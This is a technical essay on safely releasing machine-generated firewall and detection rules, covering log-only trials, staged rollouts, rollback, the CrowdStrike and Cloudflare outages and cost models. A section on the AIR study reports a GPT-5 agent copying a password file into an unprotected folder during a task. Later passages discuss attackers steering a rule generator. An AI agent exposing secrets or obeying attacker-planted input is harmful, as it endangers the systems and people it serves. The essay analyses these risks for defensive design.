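The number of matches in a log is a poor measure of the harm that blocking would do. If an app uploads a photo in 20 parts and one part matches the rule, the log shows one match. In blocking mode, the whole upload fails, and the app may resend all 20 parts repeatedly, which adds load to the server. The number of matches can also overstate the harm. If a rule matches the login page and each of the 30 pages a customer visits afterwards, the log shows 31 matches, but a blocking rule would stop the customer once, at the login. Counting the customers affected and looking at what they were trying to do is more useful.

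Log-only mode also cannot show how attackers will react to being blocked. Their requests still get through, so they have no reason to change them. Once the rule starts blocking, an attacker who is refused may try `%2e` in place of the dot within seconds. The rule will therefore probably stop a smaller share of attacks than it matched during the trial. AWS's *Testing and tuning* suggests using penetration testers and vulnerability scanners to find attacks that a firewall misses. A tester working against a blocking rule on a spare machine gets the same refusals as an attacker would and can respond to them.

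During the log-only trial, the rule does not stop attacks. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, a week of logging could be more dangerous than a few wrongly blocked requests. In that case, a team can let the rule block immediately on the affected page and keep it in log-only mode everywhere else.

### How much a clean log proves

Suppose that a trial covers n harmless requests and the rule matches none of them. If the rule wrongly matches a share p of all harmless requests, and the requests are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean log is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

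```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

The value 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. The true rate may well be zero, but any rate above 3/n would produce a clean log less than one time in 20.

After three million clean requests, the upper bound on the rate of wrongly blocked requests is one in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still block 1,000 harmless ones daily. To lower the bound to 10 a day, the team needs 300 million clean requests, or about seven hours of full traffic.

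| Clean requests | Upper bound on the false positive rate | Possible wrong blocks a day, at a billion requests | Time to collect at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | About a second |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | About four minutes |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 | About seven hours |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | Three days |

One false positive during the trial raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. If the team rewrites the rule to remove it, the count starts again from zero. Replaying the old traffic against the new version gives weaker evidence than new traffic would, because the team has just fitted the rule to the old traffic.

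The times in the table assume that the rule runs on all traffic. A rule that runs on 1% of traffic takes 30 days to process 300 million requests. Running it everywhere is quicker, but a rule that only logs can still slow down every machine, as the pattern behind Cloudflare's 2019 outage did. A sensible compromise is to run the rule in log-only mode on a few machines until crashes and slowdowns look unlikely, then on all traffic to look for false positives.

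Someone also has to sort the matches by hand, because a good rule will match some real attacks on live traffic and the log does not separate these from false positives. If a tired analyst labels ten false positives as attacks, the rule will seem to make fewer mistakes than it does.

### Repeated and unrepresentative traffic

Real requests are not independent. A monitoring program that loads the same page every second adds 86,400 requests a day to the sample but almost no information. Customers also send similar requests repeatedly. Suppose the three million clean requests came from 30,000 customers who each sent 100 near-identical ones, so that the rule would match either all of a customer's requests or none. The trial then provides only about 30,000 independent observations, and the bound rises to one in 10,000, which allows 100,000 wrong blocks a day.

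Even a huge sample provides no evidence about kinds of request it leaves out. Seven hours of traffic from a Tuesday night will not include the monthly payroll upload. CrowdStrike released the first rule of its new type on 5 March 2024 and three more in April, all without trouble. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* lists these successes among the company's reasons for trusting the rule that crashed customers' computers in July. The July rule set a condition on the 21st field, which none of the earlier rules had done.

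A trial should therefore cover a full cycle of the business, usually at least a week. The team should also calculate the bound separately for each important type of request. A log with 300 million clean requests may contain only 600 file uploads, so the bound for uploads is 3/600, or one wrong block in 200. The "../" rule could have passed a long trial on a site where customers rarely upload stylesheets.

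### Rare attacks and low error rates

A rule with a very low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the attack it looks for is rare. Take a rule that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly matches one harmless request in a million, on a service with a billion requests a day:

| Attacks a day | Attacks caught | False positives | Share of matches that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
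| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The rule is equally accurate in all three rows. With ten attacks a day, an analyst would have to open about 112 alerts to find each real one and would probably stop opening them. If the rule is set to block, it rejects 1,000 harmless requests a day to stop nine attacks. That may be worth it if each attack could empty the customer database, but not if the software behind the firewall has already been patched. A rule that should block during a wave of attacks may therefore need to return to log-only mode a month later.

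### Moving from logging to blocking

AWS advises customers to start blocking with the rule that has the fewest matches and the lowest risk of false positives. It tells them to monitor blocked requests for 24 to 72 hours, and to return the rule to count mode if it blocks legitimate traffic, before moving to the next rule. It also recommends monitoring for at least two weeks after the last rule. At this pace, twenty rules take 20 to 60 days. A generator can write twenty rules in a morning, so a large operation has to release them in groups on part of its network and check the results automatically.

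Choosing which machines receive a new version first involves a conflict between safety and realism. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and the ACSC) and the FBI, recommends that a company's own staff use a new version first, where this suits the product. Cloudflare (2026) describes releasing its ordinary software to employees, then to free customers and then to growing shares of the rest. Employees can report a fault quickly, and free customers have paid nothing. But staff may all use recent laptops on a fast connection, and free accounts don't test a feature that only large customers buy. The first stage should therefore include a few machines of every important kind. *Safe Software Deployment* lists operating systems, hardware, firmware, connection speed and location among the differences that matter.

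A health signal is a measurement that shows whether the updated machines are working properly. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, explains Cloudflare's software release system and gives as an example the share of requests that end in a server error (HTTP code 500) over ten minutes. A team might require this share to stay below 0.1%. If it worsens where the new version is running, the system restores the old version before anyone has worked out which service is at fault.

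It is important to measure the updated machines separately. If a fault breaks 5% of requests on the 1% of machines that have been updated, only 0.05% of requests across the network fail, which is below the 0.1% threshold. The failure rate on the updated machines alone is fifty times the threshold.

Server errors reveal crashes but rarely reveal an overly broad security rule, because a firewall that wrongly refuses a customer is working as designed. The team can detect such a rule better by tracking blocked requests, successful logins and completed payments. AWS recommends an alarm for unexpected rises in blocked requests. Such a rise may also mean that a real attack has started, so the team needs to compare the results with those from similar machines without the new rule. An attack on the whole network will raise malicious traffic in both groups, while a jump in refused payments only on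 the machines with the new rule strongly suggests that the rule is bad.

Gradual release does not reveal small error rates in its early stages. If a service handles a billion requests a day and a new rule wrongly blocks one in a million, releasing the rule to 1% of traffic causes about ten wrong blocks a day, too few to set off an alarm. Gradual release limits crashes and gross mistakes well, but rare false positives have to be found in the log-only trial or through customers' complaints.

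### Waiting times and automatic stops

Each stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear and for monitoring to detect it. A crash on loading shows up within minutes, but a memory leak may take a day, and a fault in the weekend backup won't appear until that backup runs. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC let each company decide how fast to release updates and ask it to weigh urgent security fixes differently from routine updates.

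When updates are frequent, long waits between release stages cause releases to overlap. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that CrowdStrike sends out detection content 10 to 12 times a day, or roughly once every two hours. One part of Cloudflare's network went through more than 50 releases in a week, often with several under way at once. If errors rise while three releases overlap, the system has to identify the faulty one or withdraw all three. Sending each update to groups of machines in a different order makes the faulty one easier to identify.

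An automatic stop acts faster than a person, but a false alarm delays good changes. Cloudflare notes that every halt of one of its configuration pipelines blocks other configuration changes. An attacker could perhaps delay a security rule that would stop the attack, by causing errors on the first machines to receive it. Engineers need a way to override a stop to release a rule, and a record of who did so.

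Cloudflare tests its release stops against past incidents. It keeps a year of measurements, about eight petabytes, and calculates how long the release system would have taken to react to each incident's signals. Brahmbhatt and colleagues report that the time for a batch of these tests has fallen from about 30 hours to two. A security team could do the same on a smaller scale with rules that have caused it problems before.

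### The expected damage from a staged release

Suppose that a release goes to 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them, and that each of the first two stages has a 90% chance of catching a faulty rule. The peak share affected is the largest share of machines that run the faulty rule at any time. Its expected value is:

```
caught at the 1% stage:       0.9 × 1%           = 0.9%
missed, then caught at 10%:   0.1 × 0.9 × 10%    = 0.9%
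missed at both stages:        0.1 × 0.1 × 100%   = 1.0%
expected peak share                              = 2.8%
```

An immediate release would expose all the machines to a faulty rule, while a staged release would expose an average of 2.8%. Of every 100 faulty rules, 90 stop at 1% of the machines, nine stop at 10% and one reaches the whole network. A team whose tests and reviewers let through ten faulty rules a year would have about a 10% annual chance of at least one reaching the whole network.

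The calculation also assumes that the second stage catches 90% of the faults that the first one missed. That is optimistic, because a fault may escape both stages for the same reason. If the second stage catches only half of these faults, the expected peak rises to 0.9% + 0.5% + 5% = 6.4%. Neither stage is likely to catch a rule that is too narrow. The attacks it misses produce no errors, so the rule goes to every machine on schedule.

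### What rollback can and cannot undo

The simplest rollback returns one rule to log-only mode or removes it, and AWS advises customers to prepare this procedure before they need it. If the rule replaced an older one, the operator also has to restore the older rule, or its protection is lost. Restoring the whole configuration to an earlier version works even when nobody knows which rule is at fault, but it also removes every good change made since. A company that adds 20 rules a day and restores a week-old version loses 139 other rules along with the bad one.

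A rollback also needs to be tested afterwards. CISA, FBI and ACSC ask for checks that the old version has been restored, safeguards against data loss, and special care where automatic rollback is not possible. They suggest that a system might switch off certain settings and keep running with reduced functions.

Rolling back a rule does not reverse the effects it has already had. Customers whose payments the rule blocked may have gone to another shop. An intruder who copied medical records under an overly permissive policy still has them after the company withdraws it. If a wrong rule locks accounts or deletes emails, someone has to find and reverse each of those actions separately. It is therefore safer for a new rule to hold suspicious emails for a few days than to delete them.

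Some failures also prevent a machine from receiving the old version. In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file after 78 minutes (VentureBeat, *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*), but recovery took about ten days. Many computers crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. Storing the last good version on the machine itself avoids this dependence on the network.

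### A rollback path that survives the failure

A faulty firewall rule may block the connection engineers would use to remove it, and a faulty access policy may reject their logins. Cloudflare concedes that its own security systems kept staff from using tools they needed in both of its global outages in late 2025. *Code Orange*, the company's account of how it then changed its procedures, reports that before the changes only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few of the tools.

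The rollback path needs its own network connection, its own login method and a command that works without the usual control panel. It should also skip the normal release stages, because waiting hours between stages would slow the repair as much as it slows the spread of a fault. The old version has already run on every machine, so restoring it quickly is less risky than releasing a new version quickly, though the rollback can still fail if other software has changed in the meantime.

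An emergency route is attractive to attackers because it bypasses the usual controls. Every use should set off an alarm, and the generator should have no access to the credentials for it. Regular drills show whether the route works. In a realistic drill, engineers switch off the normal login service and try to restore an earlier rule file on a few machines.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike now sends new detection rules to a small group of computers first and then to successively wider groups, which it calls rings. At each ring, it waits and collects data on crashes, performance and false positives before widening the release or withdrawing the rule. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes* reports that the company's vice president Adam Meyers described this process to a US congressional subcommittee. Until July 2024, CrowdStrike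 released its program code in stages but not its rule files. Meyers said that it now treats both as code.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes two measures, added after the 2024 crash, for recovering machines that a bad update has already reached. On Windows and macOS, the sensor detects repeated crashes and automatically switches to a safe mode. A separate toolkit can repair machines through another channel. These measures address the slow recovery in 2024; staged release alone would have reduced the need for recovery without making it faster.

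Customers can now also set separate update schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or pin a group of machines to one version of the rules. A pinned machine avoids the next faulty update but also misses rules for new attacks. If most customers choose to receive updates late, the early rings contain fewer kinds of machine and catch fewer faults. CrowdStrike has not said how many updates its rings have stopped, so outsiders cannot tell how well the rings work.

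### The guidance on safe software deployment

CISA (2024) published *Safe Software Deployment* on 24 October 2024, three months after the CrowdStrike outage, and ACSC (2024) referred directly to the outage when introducing the guidance. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google contributed to it. The guidance applies to configuration updates as well as program code.

The agencies' guidance sets out a sequence of planning, testing, internal use, a small first release, a controlled wider release and feedback into the next plan. Manufacturers should write down in advance what error rate they will accept and who decides what to do if it is exceeded. They should also be able to stop a release automatically or with an emergency button. The agencies advise customers against habitually staying one or two versions behind, since old versions may lack important security fixes. They urge manufacturers to make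 releases reliable enough that customers do not feel the need to wait.

The most useful advice for teams with a generator may be to treat near misses as real incidents. If a rule that would have blocked every customer is caught only in log-only mode, nobody is harmed, and a busy team will probably fix the rule and move on. But the tests and the reviewer both missed the fault, and log-only mode may not reveal the next one.

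The guidance is voluntary and contains no numbers for the size of a first release or the length of a wait. A company could follow it fully while releasing first to half its customers and waiting five minutes before the next stage.

### Cloudflare's programme and Snapstone

Cloudflare had a second global outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the faulty bot file. Its engineers changed a setting in a security tool while responding to a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. For about 25 minutes, 28% of the applications behind the network failed. Both the bot file and the new setting had reached the whole network within seconds, because Cloudflare's distribution system delivers a change to 90% of its servers almost at once.

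Two weeks later the company announced a programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over its other work, and on 1 May 2026 it declared the programme complete. The central piece is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change and releases it in steps. It monitors health signals during the release and restores the old configuration if they worsen. Teams decide what counts as one package, so Snapstone can handle a data file like the one that failed in November or a single setting like the one that failed in December. Teams could build such protection themselves before, but it took a lot of work, and many did not.

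Cloudflare has also started running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Free customers get changes first, and the most critical groups get them less often and more slowly. A written set of engineering rules now applies to all its code, and an AI reviewer flags violations for additional human review. One rule bans the function that caused a crash in November when a file was rejected.

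Cloudflare says that a repeat of the November change would now affect no more than a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because that change caused obvious errors within minutes, and staged release works best on such faults. But the company has not published how many changes Snapstone has stopped or let through, and it says only that "most" of its internal changes no longer go out instantly. That statement does not cover customers' changes, so a customer whose generator writes firewall rules through Cloudflare's API should not assume that Snapstone will stage them.

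### The outage of 20 February 2026

Before the programme was finished, it led to an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses (prefixes) to Cloudflare, which then tells the rest of the internet to send traffic for those addresses to its network. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, Cloudflare's staff did part of the work by hand. The programme aimed to replace risky manual steps with automatic ones, so engineers wrote a task to regularly find and delete prefixes awaiting deletion.

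Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the fault to one request that the task sent to the address database:

```
sent:     /v1/prefixes?pending_delete
needed:   /v1/prefixes?pending_delete=true
```

The first form gives no value for `pending_delete`, so the database program applied no filter and returned every prefix instead of only those awaiting deletion. The task then began to delete them all. The task was ordinary code, and Tuber and Trumic mention no language model.

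The task started at 17:56 UTC. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes and cut off the services that used them. The other prefixes remained in place only because the task worked through the list one part at a time. At the same average speed, it would have finished in a little over three hours.

Stopping the task ended the deletions but did not restore what had been deleted. Most affected customers had lost only the announcement of their addresses, which they could turn back on in the dashboard from 19:19. For about 300 prefixes, the task had also deleted the settings that connect the addresses to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to resend those settings to every machine and finished restoring the prefixes at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline is an hour shorter.

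Cloudflare could not roll back quickly because it kept customers' chosen settings and the state of the live network in the same database. Once the task had changed that database, there was no separate good version to switch back to. Cloudflare planned to take snapshots of the database and release them in stages, so that a bad change would no longer reach the network directly, but this system was not yet in use, so the outage is not evidence that Snapstone fails. It does show that moving to safer automation can itself be dangerous, since the new task worked much faster than the staff it replaced and was introduced before the checks meant to contain it.

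The tests had followed the steps a customer would take and never let the task act by itself. Releasing the task's code gradually might not have helped much either, because even one running copy could change a database that controlled the whole network. The task's actions needed their own limits, and Cloudflare has since planned a circuit breaker that stops changes when they come too fast or affect too many prefixes.

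A team that uses a generator to write firewall rules could also write a task to remove expired ones. If the task's query returned every rule instead of only the expired ones, it would empty the firewall, and each deletion would look routine. To guard against this, the release process can require a person to confirm any batch that would bring the day's deletions above, say, 2% of the live rules.

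## Releasing generated rules without human approval

While a rule waits for review, the attack it would stop can still succeed. In the overloaded review queue described earlier, a new candidate rule waited more than 13 working days. Whether such a delay matters depends on how quickly attackers start exploiting a flaw.

### How soon attackers act

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Attackers used exploits to get in in 32% of the intrusions. The estimated mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can greatly lower the mean, so the time to exploit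 a typical flaw may be quite different.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws for which Garrity's company, VulnCheck, found the first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. For 23.43% of them, attacks had begun by the day the flaw was listed in the public CVE catalogue, compared with 28.93% in 2025. The median time from listing to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

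Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a much shorter median of 5.0 days, down from 8.5 the year before. This is the median time until CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited flaws. The report also seems to focus on serious, newly disclosed flaws, while VulnCheck includes old ones that attackers began exploiting years later. All three companies sell protection against the threat they measure.

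For nearly a quarter of exploited flaws, a rule written on the day of the listing comes too late for the first victims, though it can still protect later ones. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some of these flaws had a public advisory before they had a CVE entry, so a generator that reads advisories could have started sooner. For a flaw near the 80-day median, a day of review makes almost no difference.

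Speed therefore matters mainly for flaws that attackers exploit within days of disclosure. Garrity counts about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of listing, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws has grown sharply. Newly exploited flaws amounted to 1.4% of the flaws published in the same six months. A team can hurry the rules for flaws under attack and review the rest at normal speed. A CISA directive that Garrity cites takes a similar approach to patches, recommending that they be applied in as little as three days when there are signs such as known exploitation or internet exposure.

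### Cloud alerts derived from a public catalogue

Cloud security posture management software keeps an inventory of a company's cloud machines and reports those with known weaknesses. Vendors usually write the detection rules centrally, test them and send them out in batches, which can take hours to days. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026) proposes that a program in the customer's own system derive the rules directly from the public vulnerability catalogue. This program is fixed code, not a language model.

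Each catalogue entry names a piece of software and gives conditions, such as a range of versions or exposure to the internet. The program works like this:

```
a rule exists if   the catalogue has an entry for software W, and
                   the company has at least one machine running W
it reports         each machine running W that meets the entry's conditions
```

Suppose an entry covers versions 2.0 to 2.4 of a web server, and the company has three machines running versions 1.9, 2.2 and 2.3. The program creates one rule and reports two machines. If engineers upgrade both to 2.5, the reports end, but the rule stays because the company still runs the software. The program withdraws the rule when the last machine running that software disappears or the catalogue drops the entry. If someone later starts a machine with version 2.1, the program creates the rule again and reports the machine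 without waiting for the next scan.

Pathak tested a prototype with 7,578 real catalogue entries and 10,000 invented machines. After a change to either list, the median time to a result was 0.009 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for a system that scans every hour. Pathak notes that ratios like this mostly reflect the length of the scan interval. In a more informative comparison, a program that also responds to each change but checks it against the entire other list needed 5,476 checks per change, while the prototype needed 16 and produced identical findings. The prototype could not derive rules for 18.3% of the 9,271 flaws published in the period he chose, because they lacked usable structured data.

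The tests do not show whether the reports are correct or how many days a real company would save. Pathak leaves the correctness of rules out of scope and expects false reports when an advisory states a condition only in prose. Bypassing the vendor also removes the vendor's testing, so a wrong version range in the catalogue would immediately affect every customer with that software. The design is still fairly safe because a rule can only report a machine, but this also means that a vulnerable machine stays vulnerable until someone patches it.

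### Guardrails that an agent writes after an incident

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent writes rules that restrict its own later actions. People write incident rules, which describe harmful outcomes and how to respond to them. When the agent uses a tool that one of these rules covers, it checks whether the step has caused an incident. If so, the agent limits the damage, restores what it can, abandons the task and then writes a guardrail rule. In later runs, the agent compares each new plan with its guardrail rules, and the system blocks any action that matches one.

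In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies the password file into an unprotected folder. The agent then deletes the copy and writes a guardrail that blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. Nobody reviews the guardrail before it takes effect, even though it is broad enough to also stop the agent from copying a harmless list of time zones.

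Xiao and colleagues tested three agents, all running GPT-5, on risky tasks. Each agent went through its tasks three times and could add or revise guardrails after each incident:

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrails at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
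| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine guardrails prevented 54 incidents, so they were not simply copies of individual tasks. But the agents repeated the same tasks in every round, which makes the test much better evidence about repeated incidents than about new ones.

A guardrail that blocked everything would also reduce incidents to zero, so the value of these results depends on how AIR treats harmless tasks. It raised no false alarms on 50 such tasks in the simulated home or on 35 in the browser. However, the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, and the code agent had no such test. By the 3/n formula for clean logs, the false positive rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 tasks without a false alarm. The test counted harmless tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, and it is unclear whether the generated guardrails were active.

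Writing a guardrail took 36 to 94 seconds, depending on the agent. That is far quicker than any review, but the first incident has already happened by the time the guardrail is written, and the agent cannot restore a deleted file.

In a separate test, GPT-5 also wrote the incident rules, which detected between 85% and 96% of incidents. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other dangerous objects. Others were too vague and likely to cause false alarms. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct incident rules written by a language model. The guardrails could have the same faults, yet they take effect without that check. The main protection is that a bad guardrail obstructs only the agent that uses it.

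### Rules that AWS Shield creates during an attack

In an HTTP flood, attackers send a website so many ordinary-looking requests that it cannot serve its customers. The attack may be over before a reviewer has read the first candidate rule for blocking it. AWS (2021) added a feature to its Shield Advanced service that creates web firewall rules during such an attack and can block the traffic without human intervention. AWS does not describe the feature as using a language model.

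AWS's *How Shield Advanced manages automatic mitigation* explains how a rule goes live:

1. Shield detects an attack and looks for a signature that separates the attack traffic from normal requests.
2. It tests the signature against past traffic to the attacked site and to every other site that shares the same list of firewall rules.
3. If the signature isolates only attack traffic, Shield installs a rule. Otherwise it installs nothing.
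4. The rule counts or blocks matching requests, depending on the customer's setting.
5. Shield removes the rule when it judges that the site no longer needs it, which may be well after the attack if the same pattern could return.

According to AWS's *Protecting the application layer with the Shield Advanced rule group*, the separate group that holds the generated rules has a priority number of 10,000,000. The firewall runs rules with lower numbers first, so the customer's own rules normally run before the generated ones. A customer can therefore admit a payment provider's requests before any generated rule can block them. The group also contains one permanent rule, which limits requests from addresses known for such attacks and does not depend on finding a signature.

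AWS's *Best practices for using automatic application layer DDoS mitigation* recommends count mode until Shield has a baseline of normal traffic, which takes between 24 hours and 30 days. A customer who later switches to blocking and sees false positives can return to count mode, and the change takes a few seconds to spread. But customers cannot view the rule group's metrics, so they may have to find false positives through other logs or complaints.

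Installing no rule when the signature is doubtful is sensible, because a rule that blocked real customers would deny them service, which is the attackers' goal. The test against past traffic does not rule out allergy attacks. AWS's description of the test gives no false positive rate.

Even this process can be too slow. AWS's *Automating application layer DDoS mitigation with Shield Advanced* warns that some attacks end before the custom rules arrive. Since 26 March 2026, the default defence against HTTP floods has been a newer rule group, which according to AWS (2025) uses machine learning to detect unusual traffic. AWS's comparison of the two services says the newer one needs about 15 minutes to learn a baseline and responds within seconds. It can block requests or send the visitor's browser a silent JavaScript test. Most real visitors should pass the test without noticing, so testing one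 by mistake usually does less harm than blocking one.

AWS seems to have introduced the replacement cautiously. ThreatCluster's *AWS Shield Advanced Enhances DDoS Protection with New Rule Group* (2026), a machine-written summary of an AWS announcement, reports that in July 2026 AWS began adding the new group, in count mode, to existing customers' firewalls.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of releasing

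A team can estimate whether to hold a rule for review by comparing two costs:

```
waiting   = attacks per hour × share stopped × loss per attack × hours of delay
releasing = chance the rule is harmful × loss per hour × hours to rollback
```

Suppose that a company suffers one successful attack every five hours and each attack costs $5,000. A generated rule would stop 80% of these attacks, but human review takes a day. Waiting for review costs an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × $5,000 × 24 = $19,200. If the rule has a 5% chance of blocking customers for two hours, at $40,000 an hour, the expected cost of releasing it without review is 0.05 × $40,000 × 2 = $4,000, so the company should release it. If blocking customers costs $1 million an hour, the expected cost of release rises to $100,000 and the company should wait. The two costs are equal when blocking customers costs $192,000 an hour.

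Other changes to the example matter just as much:

| Change to the example | Waiting | Releasing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19,200 | $4,000 | Release |
| Blocked customers cost $1 million an hour | $19,200 | $100,000 | Wait |
| There is only a 1.4% chance that attacks are happening at all | $269 | $4,000 | Wait |
| Nobody notices the harm, so it lasts three days | $19,200 | $144,000 | Wait |
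| An attacker has raised the chance of a harmful rule to 50% | $19,200 | $40,000 | Wait |
| The rule covers one product, where wrong blocks cost $500 an hour | $19,200 | $50 | Release |

The 1.4% is Garrity's ratio of exploited to published flaws, used here as a rough guess for a flaw with no reported attacks. The chance that someone attacks this company within a day is probably lower. Evidence of exploitation therefore raises the expected harm from waiting by a factor of at least 70, which is a strong reason to review most rules before release. During an HTTP flood, by contrast, the attack is certainly happening, and a wrong rule blocks customers who may not be getting through anyway.

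The formula assumes that reviewers catch every harmful rule. If they catch only 15%, waiting avoids $15,000 of the $100,000 in the second row but costs $19,200, so immediate release is cheaper even at $1 million an hour. Either way, the company still faces an expected loss of $85,000 from the faults its reviewers would miss, so it would do better to improve the review or narrow the rule.

An attacker who steers the generator can also distort the estimates. A false report of widespread attacks makes waiting look more harmful and also leads the generator to write the bad rule. The team should therefore get its evidence of exploitation from a different source than the generator's. The attacker can also time the attack so that a wrong block does the most damage, for example on the last shopping day before Christmas.

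Averages also don't show the size of the worst loss. The $100,000 in the second row is the average loss from a 5% chance of losing $2 million. A company that could not survive a $2 million loss should wait even if releasing is better on average.

The team also has intermediate options between full release and waiting. A rule limited to the vulnerable product stops the same attacks as a site-wide rule, at a small fraction of the risk. Running the rule in log-only mode for a few hours may also help the reviewer decide sooner. Cutting the delay from 24 hours to six reduces the cost of waiting to $4,800.

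### Releasing without giving the generator access

Some security engineers would reject the calculation altogether because they believe no generator should have write access to a live system. Under the three-gate framework for security operations, such access is a reason to stop a project. The formula estimates the loss from one bad rule, but a compromised generator with the firewall's password could also delete good rules or lock out the engineers who would repair the damage, which no realistic estimate of loss per hour covers.

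The generator does not need access of its own for rules to be released without human approval, because the release process already has a credential. If that process is a fixed program, text that would persuade a language model has no effect on it.

This answers the objection about the password, but a weaker version remains. If the program installs everything that passes its checks, a generator that can satisfy those checks still controls what goes live. In AIR, for example, a program adds each guardrail to the active set, and Xiao and colleagues don't describe any test of the guardrail's content that could block it.

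The team should therefore judge the checks by assuming that an attacker wrote the candidate rule and knows every check, then working out the most harmful rule that the program would still install. If the company could tolerate that rule until somebody removed it, even a strict engineer has little reason to insist on human approval first.

### Conditions that both sides can accept

The harm from a hostile rule is the loss it causes per hour multiplied by the hours it stays in force. Limiting the rule to alerts or to a narrow scope reduces the hourly loss. An expiry date limits how long the rule stays in force even if nobody notices the harm, and a tested rollback shortens that time further once somebody does. Trusted input makes a hostile rule less likely.

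If the rule that covers one product expires after 24 hours, when the review should be finished, a hostile version that nobody notices costs 24 × $500 = $12,000, and a good one saves $19,200. Even if half of such rules were hostile and all of those went unnoticed, the average saving per rule ($9,600) would exceed the average loss ($6,000). A hostile rule that blocked customers across the whole site for the same 24 hours would cost $960,000.

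These limits apply to one rule at a time. Twenty hostile rules could cost $240,000 a day, so the release program also needs a cap on how many unreviewed rules may be in force at once. The generator must not be able to renew a rule by resubmitting it under a new number. The rollback time should be measured in a recent drill.

Trustworthy input is the hardest condition to meet. A company can test a published exploit before trusting the report, but Shield has to learn from traffic that attackers send. It cannot make that traffic trustworthy, so it relies on the comparison with past traffic and on customers starting in count mode.

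For a rule that only raises alerts, testing, and limits on processor time and alert volume, are usually enough, which is why Pathak's design needs little else. A rule that blocks traffic should meet all the conditions. A person should always approve some changes before release, including rules that let traffic through, replace an older rule or widen access to data, because removing a rule later doesn't recover data an intruder has already copied.

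People can then review a rule while it is in force, and the rule lapses if nobody approves it within 24 hours. Reviewers can look at a day of real matches, which are better evidence than test results. But if reviewers fall behind, good rules will lapse in the middle of an attack, and the team will be tempted to let the program renew them automatically. A hostile rule could then stay in force indefinitely without anyone having read it.
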